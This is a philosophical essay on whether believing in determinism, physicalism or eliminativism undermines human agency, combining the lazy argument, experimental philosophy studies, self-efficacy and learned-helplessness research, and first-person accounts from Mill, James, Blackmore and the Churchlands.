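The Stoics held that fate governs everything that happens. Cicero's *On Fate* (44 BC) preserves an argument that such people have no reason to do anything:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
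4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together. If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, then calling the doctor is as fated as the recovery. Laius cannot be fated to have a son whether or not he ever sleeps with a woman. The error is in the words "whether or not", which the first two steps use without support. A determinist accepts only that an event will happen, which does not imply the fatalist's further claim that it would have happened whatever anyone did.

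Some numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose Ana wants to finish a marathon next spring, and finishing is worth 100 to her on some scale of her own. Months of training would cost her 20 on the same scale. She thinks her chance of finishing is 0.6 if she trains and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected value of each course is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost:

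- Training: 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40
- Not training: 0.3 × 100 = 30

Training leaves her 10 better off on average, so she should train. Now suppose she becomes a determinist. Finishing is worth as much to her as before, and training is just as tiring. The chances also stay the same, because they express what she can tell from her evidence about how training affects people like her. Perhaps the laws and the state of the world last year already ensure that she will finish, but she does not have that information, and her muscles and lungs will still respond to training. (The two chances must reflect what training does. If naturally fit people were simply more likely to train and also more likely to finish, the gap between 0.6 and 0.3 would give her no reason to start.)

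Fatalism does change the calculation. If Ana will finish or fail whatever she does, her chance of finishing is the same whether or not she trains. If that chance is 0.45, training is worth 25 and not training is worth 45. Any other chance gives the same difference of 20, which is the amount subtracted for training. A fatalist who decides not to train is therefore reasoning correctly, but from the false premise that training can't affect whether she finishes.

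Comparing 40 with 30 is part of how the past causes Ana to train, though a determinist may still feel that one of the two calculations is pointless because the past has already settled whether she will. If she refuses to make the comparison for that reason, her refusal will also have effects, probably including a worse chance of finishing.

### Brains and reasons

Philosophers can distinguish determinism from fatalism, but people who hear for the first time that physical causes produce all their choices may not. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, suspected that most people have no objection to determinism as such. In earlier surveys he ran with colleagues, two-thirds to four-fifths of participants said that people in a deterministic universe act of their own free will and are responsible for what they do. He thought people feared bypassing, the idea that their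 deliberation makes no difference to what they do. He also thought that describing decisions as brain events tends to suggest bypassing.

To test this, Nahmias invented a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look and behave much like humans. One group of students read that Ertan neuroscientists had discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause every decision, and that genes and physical environment completely cause those processes. Another group read that Ertan psychologists had discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision, and that genes and upbringing completely cause these. Both stories are deterministic. The students then said whether Ertans can act of their own free will and whether they deserve credit or blame.

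| | Neural description | Psychological description |
|---|---|---|
| Ertans act of their own free will | 18% (4 of 22) | 72% (18 of 25) |
| Ertans deserve credit or blame | 19% (4 of 21) | 77% (17 of 22) |

The gap is very large, but the groups were small, and Nahmias excluded students who failed a comprehension check, which exaggerates the result. About a third of those who read the neural story failed the check, and three-quarters of those who failed said that Ertans were free. Including them would raise the 18 per cent to over a third, which is still only about half the figure for the psychological story. Some of the students who failed explained that Ertans are like us and that we are free, so they may have been unwilling to suppose that the story was true.

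Nahmias mentions a rival explanation. People who read about thoughts and desires may have assumed that Ertans choose their thoughts and desires, and so never took the determinism seriously, whereas the neural story forced them to. The neural story is also ambiguous because it doesn't mention thoughts. A physicalist would say that an Ertan's thoughts are among the processes in her brain, but a student could easily conclude that chemicals cause her actions and her thoughts have no effect. So the experiment shows that a neural description threatens people's sense of freedom when it leaves out their reasons, but not that people find the neural facts threatening in themselves.

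A later scenario supports this reading. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson describe giving people a detailed account of an imaginary brain scanner that can predict decisions from brain activity. Most people did not say that such a machine would be impossible to build, nor did most say that it would do away with free will. One answer or the other would be expected from most people if they believed that free choices come from a soul beyond the brain.

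In 2007, Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran repeated the comparison of neural and psychological stories, and people again judged agents freer when the story gave psychological causes. Nahmias and Murray (2011) then asked about bypassing directly in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*. Participants read descriptions of deterministic worlds and said whether people there were free and responsible, and whether those people's wants, beliefs and decisions had any effect on what they did. Participants who denied freedom also tended to think that wants and decisions had no effect. Nahmias and Murray inferred that many apparent incompatibilists have misunderstood determinism.

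The inference could run the other way. Someone who thinks a real choice cannot have sufficient causes will deny that people's choices affect what they do in a deterministic world, because she thinks no one there makes choices. She would give the same answers as someone who had confused determinism with bypassing, so a correlation cannot distinguish the two. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a 2025 post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, argues that such answers should be taken at face value, and that people really do think determinism rules out even the ordinary agency involved in craving an ice cream and not buying one.

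*Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants. Most people seemed to understand free will as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free of constraints. The results were inconclusive on whether people think free will requires determinism to be false.

For agency, it matters less why people give bypassing answers than that they give them. A person who believes that her decisions have no effect on her actions does not meet Pereboom's efficacy condition, however she arrived at that belief. But believing in determinism does not lead everyone to think this way. In another of Nahmias's experiments, 99 students considered a universe that is repeatedly recreated from the same conditions under the same laws. Thirty of them thought that everything would happen the same way each time, including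 a lightning strike, a woman's choice of vanilla ice cream and another woman's decision to steal a necklace. None of the explanations these 30 gave suggested that the women were unfree, and their deterministic view of choice does not seem to have alarmed them.

### Effort that looks pointless

Some early experiments suggested that people behave worse after reading a text in favour of determinism, for instance by cheating more. Holton (2009), in *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will*, proposes that they lose self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry out a task, and so give in to temptation. People feel that keeping a resolution takes effort, and he thinks this feeling is one source of their sense of having free will. They can easily take determinism to mean that the effort will be futile, which is the lazy argument again. This explanation is simpler than the obvious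 one, that the text persuades readers they are not morally responsible, and it doesn't require them to have any view about moral responsibility.

Ana could suffer the effect without becoming a complete fatalist. With her original numbers, training is worthwhile if it raises her chance of finishing by more than 0.2. If a magazine article on the neuroscience of willpower leaves her thinking that training would raise her chance only from 0.3 to 0.45, training is worth 25 to her and not training is worth 30, so she gives up. She might still say that effort makes a difference, so a questionnaire that measured only whether she accepted fatalism would not detect that she now expects less from training.

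Holton's proposal was meant to explain other people's findings, so it depends on those findings being sound, but it also makes predictions of its own. If he is right, reading a determinist text should harm people's performance more on tasks that require persistence than on a quick choice between two desserts. It should also lower their confidence that they can do the task. The harm should shrink or vanish if the text also explains that effort is one of the causes of success. If people instead cheat because they no longer feel responsible, that explanation should make little difference, since it does not tell them that they deserve blame.

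### Seeing oneself from outside

Clearing up the confusion about effort might not remove all of the discomfort. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes two ways people can see their own actions. From the inside, Ana has two possibilities, and it is up to her which becomes real. She can also see herself from the outside, as one more creature in the world whose decision is an event with a history like any other. The open possibilities then seem to disappear, and so does the sense that she is doing anything. Nagel knows of no satisfactory solution, and he thinks the problem would remain even if determinism were false, because an event that happens partly by chance looks no more like Ana's own doing.

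An external description can include everything that matters. A complete account of Ana's evening would include the processes in which she compares a run with the sofa, and it would show that her choice depended on them. The students who read about Ertan neuroscientists had no such account, only a sentence about chemical reactions. But Nagel's worry is partly about how it feels to see oneself from the outside, and a fuller description might not help with that. A person could agree that her deliberation causes her action and still feel like a spectator of both.

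Ana cannot view herself only from the outside for long, because observing herself does not tell her what to do. Chevarie-Cossette distinguishes "Will I?", which asks for a prediction, from "Shall I?", which asks for a decision. He imagines a chess novice whose teacher has told him to castle. The novice knows that he will castle, but he wants to see why it is a good move before he decides to. Similarly, if Ana asks only what a creature like her is likely to do this evening, she may predict it accurately and still have to get up or stay where she is. The external view therefore cannot replace deliberation. It may still disturb people while they hold it, but Nagel's argument does not show how often or how much.

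### Deciding without beliefs

Pereboom's defence allows Ana to be a determinist as long as she believes that her deliberation is effective. An eliminativist cannot accept the defence in those terms, since he denies that anyone believes anything. Nahmias (2008), in *The Psychology of Free Will*, treats eliminativism as a threat to agency separate from determinism. Even if the laws of nature involved chance, there could still be no beliefs or desires for people to act on.

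The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker called eliminativism a kind of cognitive suicide in *Saving Belief* (1987). The charge is usually that a person must believe something to assert it sincerely, so an eliminativist who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one and is therefore wrong. The same argument can be made about decisions. Ana must believe that a run will help with stiffness if she decides to go for one for that reason, so an eliminativist who decides anything shows that eliminativism is false.

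The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on eliminative materialism explains that the statement "there are no beliefs" does not contradict itself. Critics object that eliminativists can't assert it without having beliefs. Eliminativists reply that these critics assume what they need to prove, because the principle that assertion requires belief belongs to the theory eliminativists reject. Paul Churchland illustrated this reply in 1981 with a parody in which someone who thinks living things contain a vital spirit tells a sceptic, "If you were right, you would have no vital spirit, so you would be dead, and your words would mean nothing." The sceptic is alive but has a different explanation of what being alive consists in.

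The parody defeats the quick version of the charge, but the comparison favours the eliminativist more than it should. Biologists can now explain in detail how cells stay alive without a vital spirit, but nobody can yet explain what asserting or deciding would be without beliefs, or how a lie would differ from an honest mistake. The philosopher Paul Boghossian also argues that the reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply equally to sentences. If so, eliminativists cannot call the common-sense theory false, since a sentence without content is neither true nor false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that an eliminativist could in principle develop another account of language, and that the difficulty of doing so makes the view implausible rather than incoherent.

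Eliminativists can decide what to do this evening without waiting for that account. Whatever happens in Ana's head when she compares going for a run with staying on the sofa will happen whether or not "belief" is the right word for it, and it can still lead her to run. If she became an eliminativist and concluded that deciding was pointless because science had shown that beliefs do not exist, she would be repeating the lazy argument. Her chance of finishing the marathon would still be 0.6 if she trained and 0.3 if she did not.

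## How a self-model can shape behaviour

If Ana half accepts the lazy argument, she will expect less from training. Her beliefs about what she is might also affect her in ways unrelated to how she estimates her chances.

A self-model is a system's representation of itself, which it uses to perceive, predict and act. Ana's self-model includes a sense of where her legs are, an estimate of how far she can run, and the idea that she is someone who finishes what she starts. Different theories explain how each of these guides her, and they make different predictions about what would change if she came to see herself as a purely physical system.

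### Expected control

Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguishes between expecting an action to have a certain result and expecting to be able to carry it out. Someone may be certain that four months of training would get most people through a marathon and still doubt that they could stick to it. Bandura argues that if the doubt is serious, this knowledge will not influence what they do.

People's confidence that they can do something, or self-efficacy, affects whether they attempt it, how much effort they make and how long they persist when it becomes unpleasant. They also need the skills and a reason to act. Low self-efficacy can perpetuate itself. Suppose a beginner could run five kilometres after eight weeks of practice, but she expects to fail, holds back and gives up in week three. She then expects even less of herself next time, and never finds out that she could have succeeded.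 Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, adds that people who doubt they can cope dwell on their shortcomings, which leaves them less attention for the task.

Understanding oneself as a mechanism could start this process in two ways. If Ana becomes a fatalist, she will expect training to make no difference. If she concludes that her willpower is a chemical process she can't influence, she may still think training works but doubt that she can keep it up. Physicalism implies neither conclusion, but both are easy to draw from it.

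Bandura's theory also suggests that an argument alone will often have little effect. People judge what they can do from their own past performance, watching others, what others tell them and how their bodies feel, and their own performance has the most influence. In phobia treatment, for example, people who faced what they feared changed much more than people who only imagined facing it. A magazine article about the brain is just something Ana has been told, whereas she has trained for months and seen her times improve. A beginner who has failed twice has no such evidence to weigh against the article, and Bandura notes that failures do the most damage when they come early.

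Research on learned helplessness began with animals that actually lacked control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes an experiment that Seligman and Maier published in 1967. One group of dogs received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first group but could not end them. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks and those that had received none learned to escape, but the dogs that had lacked control did not.

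Seligman and Maier explained this result with two probabilities: the chance of an outcome if the animal acts in a certain way, and the chance of the same outcome if it does not. The animal has control when, for at least one action, these differ:

P(outcome | action) ≠ P(outcome | no action)

Ana thinks she has some control over whether she finishes the marathon, because she expects training to improve her chances. A fatalist thinks training makes no difference. For the dogs that could not end the shocks, acting really did make no difference. According to the original theory, they learned that nothing they did affected the shocks and expected this to remain true, so they tried less and were slow to learn that they could escape once escape became possible.

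Words can produce similar passivity in people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) describe an experiment by Hiroto in which some people could stop a loud noise by pressing a button, while others could not stop it. Those without control tended to sit through a later noise they could have escaped. Instructions presenting the task as a matter of chance also made people passive, and people who generally thought outside forces controlled their lives were more passive too. The effect of the instructions is the most relevant here because it came from something people were told. But determinism does not imply that effort has no effect, whereas the instructions implied that it would have no effect on a particular noise in the next few minutes.

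Maier and Seligman have since reversed their explanation. Baratta and colleagues argue that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, because it strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem. An animal that can control the shock learns that it has control, and its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, then damps down the brainstem's response. When researchers silenced this region, rats still learned to stop shocks by turning a wheel, but they later behaved as helplessly as rats whose wheel did nothing. When researchers activated the region in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped well. Learning to control shocks in adolescence also protected rats from becoming helpless after inescapable shocks 56 days later.

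The original theory of learned helplessness suggests that being convinced that nothing one does matters might be enough to make a person passive. On the revised theory, the harm comes from prolonged adversity in which a person detects no control. Someone who has recently become a determinist but lives an ordinary life still turns on taps, gets answers to her questions and sees her running times improve, so her brain has plenty of control to detect. She would be at more risk during a long illness if her beliefs discouraged her from trying things that would have helped. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* points out that people who have often failed may think effort is useless even when control is possible.

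These conclusions depend on people resembling rats, and Baratta and colleagues call their own application of the research to therapy speculative. Most of the work used male rats. In female rats, being able to stop the shocks gave no protection, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit. Even in males, control does not prevent every effect of shock. Rats that could end the shocks lost as much of their preference for sugar water, a common measure of pleasure in rodents, as rats that could not. If people are similar, expecting less control might make them try less hard without changing how much they enjoy things.

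### Making sense to oneself

Ana also goes for runs because she thinks of herself as a runner. The philosopher David Velleman built a theory of action around this kind of motive in *Practical Reflection* (1989). He begins with someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue in New York, suddenly cannot remember why, and stops until the reason comes back. Velleman thinks people want to understand what they are doing as they do it, and that they often achieve this by doing what they already expect of themselves. A self-description can therefore influence behaviour as follows:

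1. Ana thinks of herself as a runner.
2. Going out in the rain makes sense for a runner, whereas staying in would need explaining.
3. She wants her actions to make sense to her, so she has an extra motive to go.
4. She goes, which confirms that she is a runner.

On this theory, a new self-description changes behaviour only if it changes which actions make sense. "I am a physical system" fits going for a run and staying on the sofa equally well, so it should not favour either, whereas "I am at the mercy of my impulses" fits staying on the sofa much better. The size of the effect depends on how strongly people want to make sense to themselves, which the theory does not specify. People often do things that puzzle them, and on a cold night Ana may care far more about staying warm than about making sense to herself.

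People get many of their self-descriptions from others. In *Making up people* (London Review of Books, 2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking uses "looping effect" for cases where a classification changes the people it describes and these changes then alter the classification. One of his examples is multiple personality. When a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Patients showed the symptoms that therapists expected and then more bizarre ones, which therapists added to the standard list. He also describes a sceptical doctor in Ontario who asked such patients for their health insurance card and would treat only the person named on it. Hacking thinks a patient who accepted this would probably become a very different person from one whose therapist drew out more personalities.

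This evidence is historical, so it can't fully separate changes in patients from changes in what therapists looked for and recorded. Hacking claims only that, whether or not the disorder is real, people could experience themselves and live among others as multiple personalities in 1985 but not in 1955.

The belief that everyone is a physical system lacks most of the features that made this loop possible. The diagnosis of multiple personality set some people apart and came with clinics, experts and a list of symptoms. Believing that everyone is a physical system implies no particular way to behave, because any behaviour fits that description. Narrower physical descriptions are more likely to have looping effects. Hacking observes that attributing overeating to a chemical imbalance relieves people of responsibility for it. Someone who hears this from her doctor, friends and newspapers learns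 what to expect of herself and what others will excuse.

### Living without talk of beliefs

McGeer (2015) argues in *Mind-making practices* that common-sense psychology is primarily a way of shaping minds, and only secondarily of explaining and predicting behaviour. She compares it with chess. If a player moves a rook diagonally, his opponent tells him he has made a mistake rather than trying to work out what rule he is following. Similarly, if Ana says her flight leaves on Tuesday when her ticket is for Monday, her sister asks how she can believe that, and Ana checks the ticket and changes her mind. Through many such corrections, people learn to believe what the evidence supports, to want what they think is worth wanting, and to act accordingly. This also makes them easier to understand.

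McGeer has a similar view of self-knowledge. When Ana says "I want to run the marathon", she is usually making up her mind or confirming a decision, rather than reporting a desire she has detected by looking inward. Other people can then hold her to it.

Churchland treated common-sense psychology as a theory, and replacing a poor theory with a better one is a gain. But if McGeer is right, adopting an eliminativist vocabulary would also deprive people of a means of influencing one another, a loss that Churchland's argument leaves out. Suppose Ana's running partner asks why she has missed three sessions when she said she wanted to train. She could answer "I changed my mind" or "Sorry, I forgot." A description of activity in her frontal lobes might explain her absence better than either, but it would not justify it or commit her to coming on Thursday.

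The outcome would depend on what people could do with the new vocabulary. If they could still tell one another that a brain state lacked support from the evidence, or that it ought to lead to action, they would be continuing the same practice in different words. If they could only describe and predict, they would find it much harder to criticise, promise and apologise. They would still act rationally to some extent, as McGeer accepts any flexible animal must to survive. Squirrels, for example, run from dogs without having to give reasons. But people would lose much of their ability to discuss how they ought to think and to try to think that way.

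Eliminativists may also have less to replace than this suggests. Kristin Andrews points out in *The Folk Psychological Spiral* that people often explain one another's behaviour by personality, habit or social custom without mentioning beliefs. In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst separates the theory of beliefs and desires from this wider everyday talk, which he argues is compatible with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Ana's partner could therefore still call her unreliable.

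Nobody has studied a community that has stopped talking about beliefs. The Churchlands describe their moods in neural terms, but they live among people who ask them what they think and want. Anyone who became an eliminativist today would be in the same position. Any effects of neural vocabulary should therefore appear slowly, as more people adopt it and stop using the old terms to correct one another.

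### The felt self

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that selves do not exist, but that some organisms have brains that contain a model of the whole organism. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he argues that the experience of being someone arises when an organism has a conscious self-model that it cannot recognise as a model.

Metzinger thinks that the self-model first developed as a tool for controlling the body, and that a system can have one without language or consciousness. His example in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008) is a four-legged robot that works out its own shape. The robot makes a random movement, records what its sensors detect, and generates 15 models of its body that might explain the result. It then makes the movement on which the models' predictions differ most, and uses the result to improve the models.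 After several rounds, it uses the best model to work out how to walk. When it loses part of a leg, it revises its model and walks with a limp.

Metzinger uses the term "transparency" for people's inability to experience their conscious self-models as models. A conscious representation is transparent to the extent that a person cannot attend to the earlier stages of processing that produced it. For example, Ana can't observe her brain working out where her legs are. She is aware only of the result, which she experiences as her legs. Her thoughts are less transparent. If she guesses that her knee is injured, she can notice that she is guessing and may be wrong. Emotions vary in how transparent they are. A man may feel that he just knows his friend is trustworthy, until the friend betrays him and he realises that his trust was a mistaken representation.

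Transparency helps to explain Frankish's point that visual illusions persist even after people recognise them as illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them, because the visual system does not use the belief that they are equal when it processes their appearance.

Parts of the bodily self-model behave in the same way. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time. People come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, although they know it is rubber. In one experiment, researchers then bent a rubber finger back to an impossible angle. Only 2 of 120 people reported pain, but many pulled their real hand away. Metzinger also describes a woman born without forearms or legs who had felt their presence for as long as she could remember, although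 she knew they were not there. The feeling disappeared temporarily when she saw herself in a mirror, or when an object or person occupied the space where she felt a limb.

The same reasoning applies to someone who accepts that she is a purely physical system:

1. Ana's brain constructs her sense of being someone partly from continual signals about her balance, heart, gut and blood chemistry.
2. She cannot attend to this process, so she experiences the result as herself.
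3. Her belief that the result is a model neither changes the signals nor lets her observe the process.
4. So she goes on feeling like a self.

Metzinger accepts this about his own theory. He writes that such discoveries "do not yet change the fundamental architecture of our phenomenal space".

The comparison with illusions is most convincing for the bodily parts of the self-model. Ana's feelings about her decisions may be easier to change, because emotions are only partly transparent. After skipping a run, she might come to notice her guilt as a reaction that could be mistaken, instead of simply feeling guilty. Metzinger predicts that if a person could experience the whole self-model as a model, the feeling of being someone would disappear. He also describes people who report having no self. Some psychiatric patients find the loss dreadful, while people who have mystical experiences find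 it unthreatening. So even if a theory did remove the feeling of being someone, some people might despair and others might be content.

### How large the effects should be

If seeing herself as a physical system makes a person expect less control, her behaviour could change a lot. Even a modest loss of confidence might make Ana give up training. She would then lose fitness, which would give her a good reason to expect less. These effects should appear mainly in how long people persist at difficult tasks. They should be strongest in people with few past successes and fade in people who keep trying and succeed.

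If the belief that one is a purely physical system changes how people talk and which excuses they accept, its effects should build up over years, and an hour-long laboratory study would miss them. Researchers would do better to compare communities or follow the same people for a long time, though it would be hard to rule out other causes.

If the belief remains only a theory, almost nothing should change. Ana would answer differently if asked what she was made of, but she would feel like the same person and run as often as before.

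Each prediction could be right about some of the people who give the same answer on a questionnaire. Suppose that accepting physicalism lowers expected control by one standard deviation in one person in ten and has no effect on the other nine. The average would fall by a tenth of a standard deviation, just as it would if everyone's expected control fell by that amount. Researchers would have to measure each person's expected control before and after the change in belief to tell these cases apart.

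## First-person reports of taking up the physical view

Few researchers have measured the same people before and after they came to see themselves as purely physical, but some people have described living with a belief like this. Their accounts show that it can accompany both despair and contentment, and they include each person's explanation of why. They can't show how common either reaction is, because people with a dramatic story are more likely to tell it. Suppose 1,000 people become physicalists, of whom 20 despair, 20 feel liberated and 960 notice little difference. If a quarter of the first two groups and one in 200 of the third write about it, there will be about 15 accounts. About two-thirds will describe a strong reaction, though only 4 per cent of the 1,000 people had one.

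### Necessity and low spirits

The philosopher John Stuart Mill grew up expecting to find happiness in reforming the world. In his *Autobiography*, he recalls asking himself in the autumn of 1826 whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He realised he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He kept working that winter out of habit, and doubted he could bear such a life for more than a year.

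A theory about the causes of his feelings made this first collapse worse, though determinism played no part in it. Mill had learned that people love or hate things because education and experience have linked them with pleasure or pain. He now thought that his habit of analysing everything had dissolved these links, and he could see nothing in nature strong enough to form them again, so by his own theory he would not recover. About six months later he read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy promises his bereaved family that he will take his father's place. Mill wept, concluded that his feelings were not dead, and slowly began to enjoy life again.

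Mill's depression came back several times, and he wrote that during these later bouts the doctrine of philosophical necessity (roughly, determinism about human character and action) "weighed on my existence like an incubus". He felt that science had proved him a "helpless slave of antecedent circumstances". He thought it would be a blessing if everyone could believe the doctrine about other people's characters and disbelieve it about their own.

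His low mood therefore came before his distress about necessity. He had also grown up with the idea that education and experience form people's feelings, and it had not troubled him while he was happy. Perhaps the idea became oppressive because he was depressed, and then made his depression harder to bear.

Mill eventually decided that the word "necessity" had misled him. Circumstances form people's characters, but people's own desires can change those circumstances. If Ana wants to be fitter and joins a running club, the club may turn her into someone who runs without needing persuasion. Her wish had causes, but it still helped form her character. Mill thought this followed from the doctrine of circumstances "properly understood". He still believed the doctrine, but once he distinguished it from fatalism, it "ceased altogether to be discouraging". He later published the reasoning in his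 *System of Logic* because he thought it might help others.

Mill's account is good evidence that a person can suffer from confusing determinism with fatalism and can recover without giving up determinism. It is weaker evidence that clearing up the confusion cured him, because he also says that Wordsworth's poems, which he took up in the autumn of 1828, brought him out of his habitual depression for good, and because he was writing decades after the events.

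The American psychologist and philosopher William James found relief by rejecting determinism. He had been unwell for years. According to the biographical article *William James*, illness interrupted his medical studies in April 1867, and he had periods of depression in which he thought about suicide for months on end. In the spring of 1870 he was reading Charles Renouvier, a French philosopher who held that people can interrupt a mechanical series of causes and begin a new one. In his diary for 30 April, quoted in *WJ on free will* (2023), James called the previous day a crisis in his life. Renouvier had defined free will as sustaining a thought "because I choose to when I might have other thoughts". James saw no reason to think this was an illusion and resolved, "My first act of free will shall be to believe in free will."

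James later gave his resolution a theoretical basis. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Relations of Belief and Will*, he argues that will and belief are two names for one psychological phenomenon, so if our wills are undetermined, our beliefs must be too. But feeling better was no evidence that his will was free, because a determinist could answer that his misery and his reading caused him to make the resolution, and that it could have done him just as much good.

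It is also unclear how much better James felt. *Edie on William James* (2008) quotes the philosopher Gerald Myers, who writes that thoughts of determinism had left James dejected and that he "seemed to recover, in part anyway". The resolution may have helped him, or he may have been able to make it because he was already improving.

Mill remained a determinist and James did not, but both men came to think that they could influence what they became. If believing in determinism had caused Mill's distress, he should not have felt better while he still believed it. The expectation of having control, which is central to Bandura's theory, explains both recoveries more easily. Two cases can't establish this, and neither is about physicalism, since a world of immaterial minds could also be deterministic.

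### Training the feeling away

The psychologist Susan Blackmore tried to change her experience to match her beliefs, rather than give up determinism or reconcile it with free will. In *Living without free will*, Blackmore (2013) distinguishes believing that free will is an illusion, as many scientists do, from having no feeling of free will, which very few report. When she has to decide something, she lets the thoughts for and against it come and go until she finds herself acting. Afterwards she avoids telling herself that an inner self made the decision.

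For example, her drive home used to take her to a set of traffic lights facing a stone wall, where she could turn right onto a fast main road or left into prettier lanes. She often agonized over which way to go as she approached. One day she stopped trying to choose and paid attention to the red light. When it changed, she drove off and turned safely, though she has forgotten which way.

Blackmore (2005) wrote in *What do you believe is true even though you cannot prove it?*: "I now have no feeling of acting with free will". The feeling had taken many years to fade. By 2013 she acknowledged that it sometimes returned, usually when she was struggling over something like an invitation. She then reminded herself not to believe it. She had more trouble losing the sense of an inner conscious self, writing, "I just keep on seeming to exist". This is what one would expect if people cannot experience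 their self-models as models.

Blackmore thinks that belief in free will causes much of people's agonising, regret and anger at themselves. Her own life seems to support this, but she also spent years practising mindfulness and meditating on solitary retreats, which might have made her calmer whatever she believed about free will. Her account still fits Spinoza's suggestion that people find relief by repeatedly applying the idea of necessity to particular events.

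Some students on Blackmore's consciousness courses found the idea deeply upsetting and asked why they would ever get up in the morning if they had no free will. She told them to stay in bed and see what happened. Some grew anxious and others enjoyed the rest, but they eventually got up because they were bored, wanted coffee or needed the toilet. This is a good practical answer to the lazy argument, because boredom and thirst don't depend on a theory of the will. It is less reassuring about marathon training, where a runner has to keep going even when she wants to stop. Blackmore does not say how many students were upset or for how long.

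She also interviewed well-known researchers. Daniel Wegner, a psychologist who argued that conscious will is an illusion, told her that his work gave him a sense of peace, because he no longer had to worry about controlling everything he did. This resembles the liberation Parfit described. Yet Wegner lived as if he had free will, and thought nearly all happy, healthy people did the same. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, was content to see his life as determined. People horrified by such ideas may be less likely to make a career of studying consciousness, so these interviews probably overrepresent people who can live with them.

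### Brain chemistry at home

Patricia and Paul Churchland believe that the mind is the brain, a claim about what people are made of and not only what causes their choices. In *Two Heads*, Macfarquhar (2007) reports that they also try to feel physical, by experiencing their thoughts as bodily sensations. They have never thought that this makes them less human. Paul recalled Patricia coming home from a frustrating faculty meeting and telling him that her serotonin levels had "hit bottom" and her brain was awash in stress hormones.

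Patricia knew she was upset and wanted a drink, but she had not measured her serotonin. Paul understood her because he could translate the chemistry back into everyday terms. The story shows a change in how the couple talk, but not necessarily in what they feel. Paul's description of cutting himself while shaving is better evidence of a change in experience. He notices a sharp pain, which he attributes to A-delta nerve fibres, and a couple of seconds later a deeper, lingering pain, which he attributes to C fibres. He can observe that delay himself, but someone who had never heard of either fibre might notice it too if a friend told her to wait for the second pain.

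The Churchlands also hoped to bring up their children in the language of science. One evening by the fire, Paul was teaching their son, then three or four, to see the flames as a physicist would. The boy was fascinated, but Paul realised that his son would barely be able to talk about a fire with a friend his own age. Paul worried that the vocabulary might isolate the boy, and decided it was better to wait until the world had changed.

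Patricia Churchland's feelings about being a brain changed slowly. In a passage from her book *Touching a Nerve*, quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *my brain my self*, she says that she often thinks of her brain as "that" and of herself as "me", and has only lately begun to think of her brain "as me". She had been writing about the brain for decades by then. Cook (2025), in *Patricia Churchland on Brains R Us*, quotes her as saying that the idea "takes some getting used to" but that she is "not freaked out by it". In her autobiographical essay *Patricia Smith Churchland* (2024), she remembers holding a human brain in an anatomy laboratory and feeling "an almost reverential humility" towards tissue that had embodied someone's love and knowledge.

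Paul seems to have needed some reassurance. He told Blackmore he found it comforting that brains are too sensitive to tiny differences for anyone to predict what they will do, so people need not fear that they are just robots. This is a strange comfort, because a system can be unpredictable without having any control over itself. The weather is one example, and it is unpredictable for similar reasons.

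The couple's contentment is weak evidence of how it feels to lose a belief in the soul, because Paul decided at about eleven or twelve that thinking was probably just electricity, and Patricia says she has long known that there was only the brain. They also had successful careers and a close marriage, which might have kept them content under almost any theory of mind. Their lives also don't show what it is like to live as a thoroughgoing eliminativist. In Macfarquhar's account, Paul doubted that the category of belief would match anything in the brain, but did not conclude that there were no beliefs. Patricia told Prospect magazine that "we don't understand how consciousness emerges from the physical brain", which an illusionist would not normally say.

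### Feeling like a machine

People can believe they are machines without feeling lifeless or detached. The neuroscientist Kevin O'Regan told Blackmore that he had wanted to be a robot since childhood, and had thought that other people were robots too but did not realise it. He still said he believed he had free will, and added that even robots believe this.

People with depersonalisation can feel like machines without believing that they are. They feel detached from their thoughts, emotions, body or actions, or feel that they do not control them. Many also experience derealisation, in which their surroundings seem unreal or dreamlike. Patients often say they feel like a lifeless robot or an automaton, according to *Self, Me, or I?*, a review of disorders of the self. Their reality testing remains intact, so they can tell that the feeling does not match the facts. Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues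 (2024), in *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*, quote someone who describes watching herself act: "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control".

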